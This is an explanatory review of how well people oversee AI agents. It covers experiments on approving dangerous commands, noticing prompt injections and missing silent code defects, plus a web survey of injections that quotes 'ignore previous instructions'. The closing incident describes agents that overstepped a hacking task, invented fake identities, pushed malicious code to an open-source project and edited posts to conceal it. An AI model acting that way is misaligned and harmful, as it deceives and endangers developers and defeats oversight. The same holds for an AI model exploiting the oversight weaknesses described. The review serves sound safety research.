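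Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. After adjustment for the type of email and other factors, their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower. This difference is very unlikely to be chance, but it is tiny compared with the differences between emails. About 31% of recipients clicked on a message about vacation policy, and only about 2% clicked on one about an Outlook password. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once, including hundreds who had not clicked on any of the first seven emails. The health system's compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference, since people who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

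Few employees got much training. Only people who clicked saw the training page, typically about 10% of staff in a given round. Employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. The 1.7 points therefore measure the benefit of running such a programme, which could be smaller than the benefit of paying attention to the lesson.

People who completed an interactive exercise later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who started one without finishing. Ho and colleagues think the exercise itself probably helped, because people who finished a static page showed no such advantage. But an interactive exercise takes more effort to finish than a static page, so the people who finish it may be more careful to begin with, which could also explain their lower odds of clicking.

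Several earlier studies found larger benefits. In laboratory role-plays, volunteers got better at spotting phishing, but in one study they spent 15 minutes on the training. Kumaraguru and colleagues found that employees clicked less over successive rounds of imitation emails, as did Hillman and colleagues. Neither study compared them with an untrained group, so the decline may have come from differences between the emails. An employer that sent the vacation email first and the password email last would see clicks fall from 31% to 2% even if nobody had learned anything. Siadati and colleagues also found a benefit among 19,000 employees, but they had to estimate it with a statistical model because the employer hadn't assigned training at random.

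Other randomised trials at real workplaces had results closer to San Diego's, or worse. Caputo and colleagues found no significant benefit from training. Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that those who received training clicked on phishing emails more often than those who didn't. In a smaller follow-up, training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning of consequences for anyone who failed again. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists.

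The click rates don't directly show how many attacks people caught, because someone who didn't click may have recognised the attack or may never have opened the email. The trial also didn't measure how people treated genuine emails, so the small improvement may reflect general wariness rather than better judgment.

### How an overseer's job compares

The baggage studies suggest that the pace of work matters more than the hours alone, and an AI agent can set a fast pace. A screener who checks about seven images a minute has less than nine seconds for each. An overseer can click "approve" in that time but can't read a long email or web page.

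Threat Image Projection (TIP) inserts fake threats into airport screeners' X-ray images, so screeners see threats more often and learn whether they caught them. Employees get a simulated phishing email about once a month, though they hear about it only if they fall for it. Overseers of AI systems get no such practice or feedback unless someone sets up similar tests.

In all three jobs the attacker can adapt. Roth told Congress that the TSA faces a constantly evolving threat and must stop every attack, while a terrorist has to succeed only once. Anyone who tests an attack on an airport risks arrest. Someone who writes phishing emails can send ten versions and keep the one that a third of people click on. An attacker who targets AI agents can often test wordings privately on the same model that the victim uses, and learn which ones work before any overseer sees them.

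Screeners at least know what they are looking for. The TIP libraries contain guns, knives, bombs and a small category of other items, and a gun is suspicious in anyone's hand luggage. Overseers have no such list, because a planted instruction can call for almost any action the agent can take. Whether an action is wrong depends on what the user wanted, as with marking the deadline notice as read in the public competition.

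## Experiments with people supervising AI agents

Studies of screeners and radiologists can only suggest how an overseer of an AI agent would behave. In a few recent experiments, researchers had people supervise an agent and planted dangerous commands, prompt injections, faulty code or manipulative web pages. The fine-print experiment, which gave people no agent to supervise, provides a baseline.

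### Dangerous commands in permission prompts

Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software on the user's computer. In manual mode, a permission prompt shows each command before it runs, and the user approves or rejects it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that the company was moving most users to auto mode, in which a classifier (a program that judges whether an action is dangerous) reviews the commands instead. Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment on how well people review commands.

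Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approval did no harm.

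The testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including all but six of those that people blocked. The usual formula gives the margin of error for the human catch rate:

standard error = √(0.136 × 0.864 / 1,053) ≈ 0.0106

95% interval ≈ 13.6% ± (1.96 × 1.06) points ≈ 11.5% to 15.7%

This interval allows only for luck in who took part. It would be just as narrow if the testers behaved quite unlike real overseers.

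Testers caught a dangerous command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to permission requests as they see more of them. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't say how many were in each group. If testers who clicked quickly also got through more prompts, part of the drop would reflect which testers reached the later prompts. Fatigue can't be the whole problem, because about five in six testers approved the command even when it came early.

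Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for this test. The nearest substitute is the 3% of permission prompts that Claude Code's actual users reject. Combining that with the testers' catch rate gives:

d′ = z(0.136) − z(0.03) ≈ −1.10 + 1.88 ≈ 0.8

c = −[z(0.136) + z(0.03)] / 2 ≈ (1.10 + 1.88) / 2 ≈ 1.5

On these figures, the testers were poor at telling dangerous commands from routine ones and very reluctant to reject anything. But the calculation is only illustrative, because the two rates come from different people doing different work. Real users may also reject a harmless command because they would prefer another approach, and some of the commands they reject may be harmful. The result depends heavily on the rate assumed:

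| Assumed false alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Without a false alarm rate, it is also unclear why the catch rate fell. Suppose testers early in a session rejected 3% of harmless commands, which would put their d′ at about 0.9. If they then became more reluctant to reject anything but their d′ stayed the same, their catch rate would reach 5% when they rejected only 0.5% of harmless commands. Greater reluctance could therefore explain the whole fall, even if testers could still recognise danger as well as before.

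The test setting could bias the result in either direction. None of the testers' own files were at risk, and paid workers may want to finish quickly. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Working developers aren't obviously stricter. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that 61% of surveyed developers who carefully reviewed most or all generated code still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

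Giving each tester only one dangerous command kept them from learning what to look for, and it made the command about as rare as an attack might be in a long working session. But it also means the study can't show whether a few testers would catch nearly all such commands or every tester would catch about one in seven, which would matter to an employer choosing overseers.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since a low human catch rate makes its classifier look better, and it published the figures in a product announcement. It describes the commands as "clearly dangerous" but doesn't list them, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. However, the figures also reflect badly on a safeguard Anthropic had been offering, and an outside vendor recorded the approvals. A repeat by researchers with no product to sell would still be valuable, but manual approval would look dependable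 only if the catch rate were several times higher.

A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the agent should have done. The study compared approval of each action by the person, review of each action by an AI model, and rules that the person wrote in advance. The rules blocked less of this overreach than either kind of action-by-action review. A human explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions as they came up. The paper's summary of the study doesn't give the rates.

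### Prompt injections and compromised agents

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested in *Are You Sure?* whether people notice when an attacker has compromised their AI agent. They built a platform called HAT-Lab with nine scenarios, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email and comparing travel prices. In five of them, a prompt injection misled the agent. In the other four, the attacker had tampered with the agent's memory or tools, or private information leaked from one task into another.

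The 303 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. They were unusually familiar with AI. About half used AI language models every day, and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs. Each person completed three scenarios in about 40 minutes and received one of three kinds of warning. One group got the mildest warning, a single notice at the start. Another group saw a small reminder beside every response from the agent. The third group got the strongest warning, an alert that interrupted their work when the agent's output looked suspicious and that they had to acknowledge.

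Afterwards the researchers asked whether people had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output.

| Warning | People, according to the results table | Share who reported something odd |
|---|---|---|
| Single notice | 183 | 8.6% |
| Constant reminder | 60 | 20% |
| Interrupting alert | 60 | 25% |

With the single notice, only 2.7% correctly described the attack. With the alert, 17.2% did.

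Li and colleagues describe the figures in the last column as shares of participants, but they appear to be shares of tasks. The 8.6% figure matches 47 of the 549 tasks that 183 people completed, but it doesn't match any whole number of those people. Elsewhere, they report that 85 of 303 people (28%) noticed at least one attack. That figure better reflects how many people ever became suspicious, but the share of tasks is closer to a catch rate.

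Even 8.6% may be too high, because anyone who answered "unsure" counted as having noticed. Every task contained an attack, so we can't tell how many people would have reported something odd about an honest agent. When Nartker and colleagues asked a similar question about displays with nothing unexpected in them, about 7% of viewers said they had noticed something. That was a very different task, but if people answer questions about agents similarly, the single-notice group may have noticed almost nothing.

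The questions may also have raised the reported rates by alerting people to the manipulation. In the questionnaire for the cover-letter scenario, the researchers asked whether anything seemed odd and then told people that one letter contained manipulated content. If the other questionnaires did the same and people filled them in one after another, they knew about the manipulation before they answered for their second and third tasks.

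A more serious flaw is that the reported group sizes conflict. According to the paper, random assignment put 101 people in the single-notice group, 103 in the reminder group and 99 in the alert group, but the results table lists 183, 60 and 60, with no explanation. Both sets add up to 303, so nobody is missing, but some people seem to have been in a different group from the one they were assigned to. If the 183 include people who took part at another time or under other conditions, the warnings may not be the only difference between the groups. The gap between the single notice and the two stronger warnings is too large to be chance, but its cause is less certain than the design implies. The gap between the reminder and the alert could easily be chance.

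Many of the attacks were also hard or impossible to see. In at least three scenarios, the planted text was invisible in the document the agent read. Some attacks had visible effects, such as the German spelling "Universität" in a cover letter or a mention of the traveller's recent heart surgery in a flight booking. Others left little to notice. In one, a rival company's taxi fare was $10 too high, and in another, the email agent sent out private information and then deleted the evidence. Missing a deleted email is mostly not a failure of oversight, unlike missing the mention of heart surgery.

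This difference affected how much the alert helped. When the alert replaced the single notice, the share of tasks in which people reported something odd rose from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for travel and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the effort of checking, since an odd spelling is easier to confirm than a wrong fare. Most people reported nothing unusual even after an alert had stopped them at a suspicious output, though each figure for the alert seems to rest on about 20 people.

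People who missed the attacks often said that they trusted AI more after the experiment, especially if they had seen the reminder or the alert. One IT professional said that the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". The single notice had a different problem, since only 24% of the people who were shown it noticed it.

### Did expertise help?

Li and colleagues conclude that experts were more vulnerable than other people, which they call the "Expert's Paradox". By experts they mean people with advanced IT or coding skills. These people reported something odd less often under all three warnings:

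| Warning | Experts | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Single notice | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Constant reminder | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 22.2% | 26.5% |

The gaps are too small to show that technical skill made people worse at noticing attacks. With the single notice, the percentages correspond to 14 of 207 tasks for the experts and 33 of 342 for everyone else, a difference that chance could easily produce. Chance could also explain the difference when all three groups are pooled, about 12% for the experts and 15% for the others. In one coding scenario, none of the experts noticed the attack, compared with 8.1% of the others, but that scenario involved few people. Surprisingly, though, the results give no sign that technical skill helped.

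People's confidence in their ability to spot problems with AI didn't predict their success either. Confident people spotted problems in 8.0% of tasks, and less confident people in 8.9%. The rate was 24% among people who found the agent's output inconsistent with what they expected, compared with 7% among those who didn't. Li and colleagues treat this as evidence that a questioning attitude helps, but noticing an error could also be what led people to rate the output as inconsistent.

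### Faulty code that passes its tests

Technical skill did help in an experiment where the flaw was technical. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent to complete six short Python programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, it made an error that failed an automatic check, with a comment that pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, the code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic check didn't catch.

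Participants had the means to find the silent defects. They could read the code on the screen, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. The introduction explained that the automatic checks covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so anyone who tried a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero.

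Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference. The rate also varied widely by task, from 8% for the hardest defect to 75% for the billing error, so the overall figure reflects the choice of defects as much as the people.

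Participants gave little sign that they knew when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained (79%), the person rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. When they fixed the defect, they also spent more of their time not typing, which may mean they were reading or thinking. Finding and fixing an error takes time, so the extra minutes may be partly a result of success.

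Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each attempt failed, which none of the other experiments did in such detail:

| Stage | Number of tasks | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Silent defects | 71 | |
| Person did more than the compulsory check | 65 | 92% |
| Person examined a risk relevant to the task | 40 | 62% |
| Person produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Person recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
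| Person fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all of these stages.

More attempts failed when people had to decide what to check than at any other step. In 23 of the failed attempts, they made a general check, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its own code. This would have looked diligent to an observer, and an employer who measured oversight by counting checks would have given these people nearly full marks.

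In five cases, people had the evidence in front of them and misread it, the same kind of error a radiologist makes when looking straight at a nodule and dismissing it.

### Alertness after a visible failure

In the same experiment, participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. A single good result may have been enough to make them relax after the failure, much as people check a machine less after it has been reliable.

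That would matter a great deal to oversight if true, but the evidence is thin. Only six people contributed to the group of 11, and the two groups had different mixes of tasks, though the difference in results remained after an adjustment for difficulty. The counts also show 13 defects fixed after a visible failure, while the paper's overall rate of 40% implies 14. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, its result becomes 2 of 11, and a standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.14, which is weak evidence of any difference between the groups.

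Overall, people fixed silent defects about as often before seeing a visible failure (39%) as after (40%). If visible failures make people more careful, the effect seems to wear off too quickly to change the average.

The effect of feedback on people's own mistakes may have lasted longer. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but were more likely to recognise a defect. Practice could also explain the improvement, because every participant received the feedback before the second round.

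These coding errors were accidental, with no attacker or injected text. The experiment is relevant to manipulation because an injected instruction can make an agent write harmful code that runs normally. An attacker would try to make such code harder to spot than a missing refund. Two-thirds of the tasks had defects, so rarity explains little of the 39% figure. Overseers who rarely encounter defects would probably do worse.

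### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Dark patterns are interface designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites, each with a different dark pattern. Without saying what the study was about, they asked 22 people to complete eight tasks themselves and to supervise OpenAI's browser agent Operator on the other eight.

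Participants supervised a recorded agent by watching a video of its screen next to a written account of its actions. They could pause the video, show approval by letting it continue, or show disagreement by skipping the task. Using a recording gave everyone the same agent to supervise, but it meant they couldn't take over and correct a mistake.

People avoided more of the manipulations when supervising than when working alone. Tang and colleagues write that this was true in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results table has ten improvements, four ties and two declines. The results for the dark patterns that caused most trouble were mixed:

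| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings chosen in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage comes from roughly a dozen people or fewer, so individual rows are unreliable.

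The agent may account for much of the overall improvement. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns without help and stopped to ask the user about the other five, shown in the table. If it did the same in the recordings, supervisors had nothing to catch in those 11 tasks. In the five tasks where they had to decide, they avoided the manipulation about 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% when they worked alone. So supervising seemed to help, but only where the agent had already brought the decision to their attention.

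Supervisors also avoided some manipulations without recognising them. They often stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Overseers can stop attacks this way, but they will also stop some tasks unnecessarily. The experiment couldn't measure how often this happens because every website contained a dark pattern.

Between such moments, most people let the agent continue. Tang and colleagues argue that supervision caused "attentional tunneling", in which people followed the agent's chosen path and overlooked the rest of the page. When asked whether they had noticed a dark pattern, supervisors answered "no" 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone. The paper reports no significance test for this difference, and with 176 answers in each condition, it could be due to chance.

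The interviews are better evidence. Four people said they had looked only at the product the agent selected. Two others inspected the single tab it opened and missed manipulated alternatives elsewhere. One said of the remaining products, "I did not even see other ones". Eight described switching between the video and the written account, often missing actions as the screen changed. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices, which left less attention for the page.

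Tunnelling of this kind isn't always harmful. For example, nobody loses anything if the overseer misses a false claim of scarcity beside a product that the agent doesn't buy. Tunnelling becomes harmful when the agent's path looks sensible only because the overseer doesn't see the better options. One participant accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, but decided after returning to the website that they might be too small.

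Most people examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it. The recorded agent asked only at important moments, such as before placing an order, while the coding agent asked repeatedly, which may explain why its testers approved dangerous commands.

### People doing the agent's tasks

About 90% of the people in the fine-print study by Chen and colleagues fell for the malicious privacy policy, even though they had no agent to trust or to distract them. When a planted link led to a page that asked for private details, 38% followed the link and entered their details.

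The agents appear to have resisted the fine print better than people did, with success rates for the attack between 18% and 74%. But failure was defined differently for the two groups. An agent failed only if it carried out the command buried in the policy, while a person failed by accepting the policy and then entering unnecessary details. The instructions were also deliberately vague about which details to enter.

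The study is more informative about whether people realised what had happened. Chen and colleagues asked participants before and after each task how willing they would be to let an AI agent do it. Their answers didn't change significantly for any of the six kinds of attack, even though most of them had just given private information to an attacker on at least one page. They may not have noticed the attacks, or they may have noticed and expected an agent to cope better.

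### Which of the five steps failed

An overseer can catch a manipulation only if it appears on their screen and they look at it, notice it, recognise it as wrong and act. The experiments differ in which of these steps they can test.

| Experiment | Was the problem on the screen? | Where people most likely failed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | Yes, in the permission prompt | Looking or noticing, but possibly recognising or acting |
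| Prompt injections and compromised agents | Sometimes only the effect, sometimes almost nothing | Showing in some scenarios, noticing and recognising in others |
| Silent defects | Yes, in the open code | Looking at the relevant part |
| Dark patterns | Only if the agent displayed that part of the page | Showing and looking, and sometimes recognising |
| Fine print | Yes, for anyone who read the policy | Probably looking |

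The evidence for this diagnosis is strongest for the silent defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, the person never produced evidence of the defect. In five, they had the evidence but didn't realise what it meant, and in four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Knowing more about what a defect looks like would have helped directly in only a few cases, unless it also told people where to look.

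Recognition was also a large problem in the HAT-Lab experiment. When people reported something odd in a task, they correctly described the attack about a third of the time under the single notice and about two-thirds of the time under the alert. However, a correct description had to explain how the attack worked, which is more than an overseer needs to know. Someone who thinks a flight booking shouldn't mention heart surgery can stop it without knowing how the detail got there. The researchers didn't record whether people would have stopped the tasks they found odd.

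Chen and colleagues think people missed the fine print because they were inattentive and used to ignoring legal text. That is very plausible, but the researchers didn't measure whether anyone read the policy. In the dark-patterns experiment, the agent controlled part of what supervisors could see. If it didn't scroll down to the terms, even an attentive supervisor couldn't read them in the recording.

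Approvals of the dangerous commands are the hardest to explain, because Anthropic recorded only whether testers approved or rejected them. Some testers may have read the command without understanding it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show commands but not their effects on the user's files, so a request to run a setup script can look routine whatever the script contains. Other testers may have recognised the danger but approved the command because they were in a test environment. But people are unlikely to forget what a dangerous command looks like within 50 prompts, so the lower catch rate later in sessions suggests that many had stopped reading or had become unwilling to interrupt. Anthropic could have distinguished testers who had read the command from those who hadn't by asking everyone who approved it what it would have done.

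## Observations of AI agents in use

People in an experiment know someone is watching, and they rarely have anything of their own at stake. Records of ordinary use avoid both problems. But usually nobody knows which of the agent's actions were harmful, so nobody can count the ones people missed.

### What approval rates can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. The mix of users may also have changed, because people who disliked the prompts could switch to auto mode from March onwards. Anthropic did not explain the increase in either account.

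Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click by reflex, but grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, even a very careful user would approve nearly everything. Let p be the share of prompts that are harmful, H the catch rate and F the false alarm rate. Then

rejection rate = p × H + (1 − p) × F

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. A user who rejects every harmful prompt and 2.9% of the harmless ones will reject 3% overall, the same as a user who rejects no harmful prompts and 3% of the harmless ones. The rejection rate would be more informative if harmful prompts were common. If 10% were harmful, users who rejected only 3% of prompts could be rejecting at most 30% of the harmful ones.

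Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which Anthropic cites as evidence that they examine plans more closely than commands. They probably do, but a user can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety, and rejecting it is a natural way to ask for changes. A command to list the files in a folder gives the user much less to disagree with.

To find out whether users are paying attention, researchers would need to independently judge a random sample of prompts, including approved ones, and count how many harmful ones users had approved. Response times would also help, because a user who approves a long script in half a second hasn't read it. Researchers could also plant a dangerous command, as in the experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

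To test its classifier, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Some came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, and in others someone flagged the action afterwards. So employees do stop some harmful actions, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 52 they stopped.

Users' settings are more revealing than their approvals. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without an approval prompt. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly as permissive. About 62% had bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

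Users who have turned prompts off can't catch anything by reading them, whereas someone who approves a prompt may have read it first. Some users may have had good reason to turn prompts off, such as running the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it could do little damage. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that people still received.

### Sessions that ended in harm

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was, and separately on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live company database.

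Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison has serious weaknesses. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions, and the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If both modes had the same number of sessions and 24 in each ended in serious harm, the modes would be equally safe. But if the safety systems flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions and only 380 manual ones, the shares would be 2.4% and 6.3%.

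Users also chose their own mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), auto mode launched on 24 March as a preview for customers on one plan and became generally available on 10 July. People who tried it in May and June may have differed from other users. Their work may have differed too, because Anthropic advised customers to keep reviewing actions by hand on high-stakes infrastructure, and those who followed that advice would have used manual approval where mistakes do the most damage.

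The grading model may also have made mistakes, and Anthropic doesn't report checking its grades against human ones, so the result is weak evidence that auto mode is safer. It is better evidence that serious unrequested harm occurs under manual approval, though in some of those sessions a standing rule may have allowed the action without prompting the user. The result can't be used to calculate the share of harmful actions that users catch, because it doesn't count the ones they refused. Anthropic also doesn't say whether manipulated inputs caused any of the harm.

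### How often an overseer would meet an injection

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how common prompt injections are on the public web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of an October 2025 web archive, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After removing tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed such attacks, they found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

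The most common wording in the injections instructed the AI system to return random numbers, apparently to spoil the data of companies that copy websites automatically. Others asserted copyright, or tried to expose bots by telling any AI system that read the page to include a certain word in its reply. Most of the injections did not try to steal anything. In a larger collection of 15,387, which included finds from two other search services, only 13 tried to extract secrets or a system's own instructions.

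Only 1.7% of the injections that the researchers could classify were visible to people. About 70% of all the injections were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments in the code. For the rest, the researchers reloaded the pages in January 2026 and tested whether the text appeared on screen. They classed 236 as visible and 2,703 as hidden by tricks such as tiny or faint lettering. Another 1,583 had disappeared by then, and 86 were on pages that wouldn't load.

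That percentage may be somewhat low. The researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background fell below 4.5 to 1, a common accessibility standard, but many people can read slightly fainter text. They also counted text outside the visible part of the window as hidden, though a person might be able to scroll to some of it. Even if people could read all 2,703 "hidden" passages, about four in five injections would still be invisible.

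The count of injections is also a lower bound. A search for known English phrases misses new wordings, other languages, disguised text and instructions inside images. The archive leaves out most pages behind a login, and a website can show an injection only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else. The numbers may have grown since then. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google report that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

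As a rough estimate, an agent that reads 1,000 random web pages a day would reach a page with an injection about once every four months, given a rate of eight pages per million. The 236 visible injections were on 222 pages, which is at most one page in about five million. At that rate, the agent would reach a visible injection that its overseer could notice about once in 15 years. If the search missed nine injections out of ten, the agent would reach a page with an injection about every 12 days and one with a visible injection about every 18 months.

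An agent's exposure to injections depends on which pages it reads, and those aren't a random sample of the web. The injections were concentrated on a few hundred websites. They were less common on the most popular sites but more common on some job boards and shopping sites, so an agent that screens job applications could come across them regularly. The measurement leaves out email, where an attacker can choose the victim and send the text directly.

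Still, visible injections are probably far rarer for most overseers than targets were in any of the laboratory experiments. Even the ultra-rare items in the Airport Scanner game, which players usually missed, appeared in up to 0.15% of searches, nearly 200 times the share of web pages with any injection. Nobody knows how well people detect something they may encounter once in several years, and this would be very hard to test.

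### What developers say they do

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. Twelve of them used agents every day. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never chose to read its reasoning. When they did look, they skimmed. They were more likely to suspect a problem because a task was taking unusually long than because they had seen the agent do something wrong.

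Instead, these developers put their effort into preparing tasks and checking the results. One read and approved every line of code going into a larger system. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that developers saw little need to watch because they had divided the work into small pieces that were easy to check later. Checking later is sensible for ordinary coding errors, but it is too late if an injection has already made the agent send out a password.

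Developers also took shortcuts in their reviews. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, and some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. An agent that reads a poisoned document after its plan is approved may do things that were not in the plan. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants left most of the silent defects in code that had passed its automatic check.

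Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for the same large company as the researchers, and the interviews are now more than a year old. Salerno and colleagues provide newer evidence. They conducted 18 interviews in mid-2026 and a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. Most said they were attentive, but their answers to more specific questions were less reassuring.

| What people said about permission requests | Share of 107 people |
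|---|---|
| They pay close attention to permissions | 70.1% |
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |

These percentages correspond to 75 people who said they paid close attention and 51 who said they read requests carefully. So at least 24 people said they paid close attention but did not say they read carefully. They may have meant that they watched for certain danger signs. About a third said they checked which file a request named, and a quarter looked mainly at the command or title.

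Interviewees gave familiar reasons for becoming less careful. One had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that the interviewee "stopped caring". Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Several relaxed when the agent was in a sandbox.

People said they were more careful with requests that looked risky. About 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access. Read-only access limits accidental damage, but an injection reaches the agent through what it reads. People are therefore likely to approve the request that exposes the agent to an attack, and can then stop the attack only when the agent tries to act on what it has read.

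People may well be less careful than they say. The survey relied on unpaid volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and online forums, who may care more about permissions than most users. Few people like to admit that they approve things without reading them. Salerno and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study that found that developers did not review code the way they said they did.

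Claude Code's approval rate doesn't contradict the survey, since careful readers would also approve most harmless requests. The controlled test is harder to reconcile with the survey, because if about half of the paid testers had read each request carefully, they should have blocked far more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The survey respondents were different people and may be more careful with their own files. But until someone measures both reported habits and catch rates in the same people, the respondents' descriptions of their habits can't be used as a catch rate.

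### A wrong method with the right answer

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing whether AI agents could do its routine work properly. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those figures across the group.

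The agent produced a tidy file, and its answer fell within the range the scientists had set as correct, so they believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average.

This was an ordinary error, with no planted content, but it shows that even experts can approve a result they would have rejected if they had seen how the agent reached it. These scientists were unusually well placed to find the mistake, because their job was to evaluate agents and they had a written standard for the correct method. Someone who only wanted the answer would have had little reason to check how the agent reached it.

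In another task, the agent had to identify when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher did a quick visual check of a graph. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so if the lines didn't alternate, something was wrong. This check would expose a major error but not a mismatch of one video frame, which could attach every label to the wrong moment while the graph still looked normal.

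Reviewing every step would catch more, but it can take longer than people will accept. Passi and Singh describe how Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

### Incidents in which people caught or missed an attack

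In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered that some agents had gone beyond their assigned task, a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The agents had open access to the internet, with some of their safety filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions.

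In the most serious case, an agent offered malicious code to a public open-source project, where volunteers review changes proposed by strangers. It had researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities. According to the technical report, as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, a second account posed as another person and endorsed the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a comment in which the agent complained, "I don't think your warning is fair".

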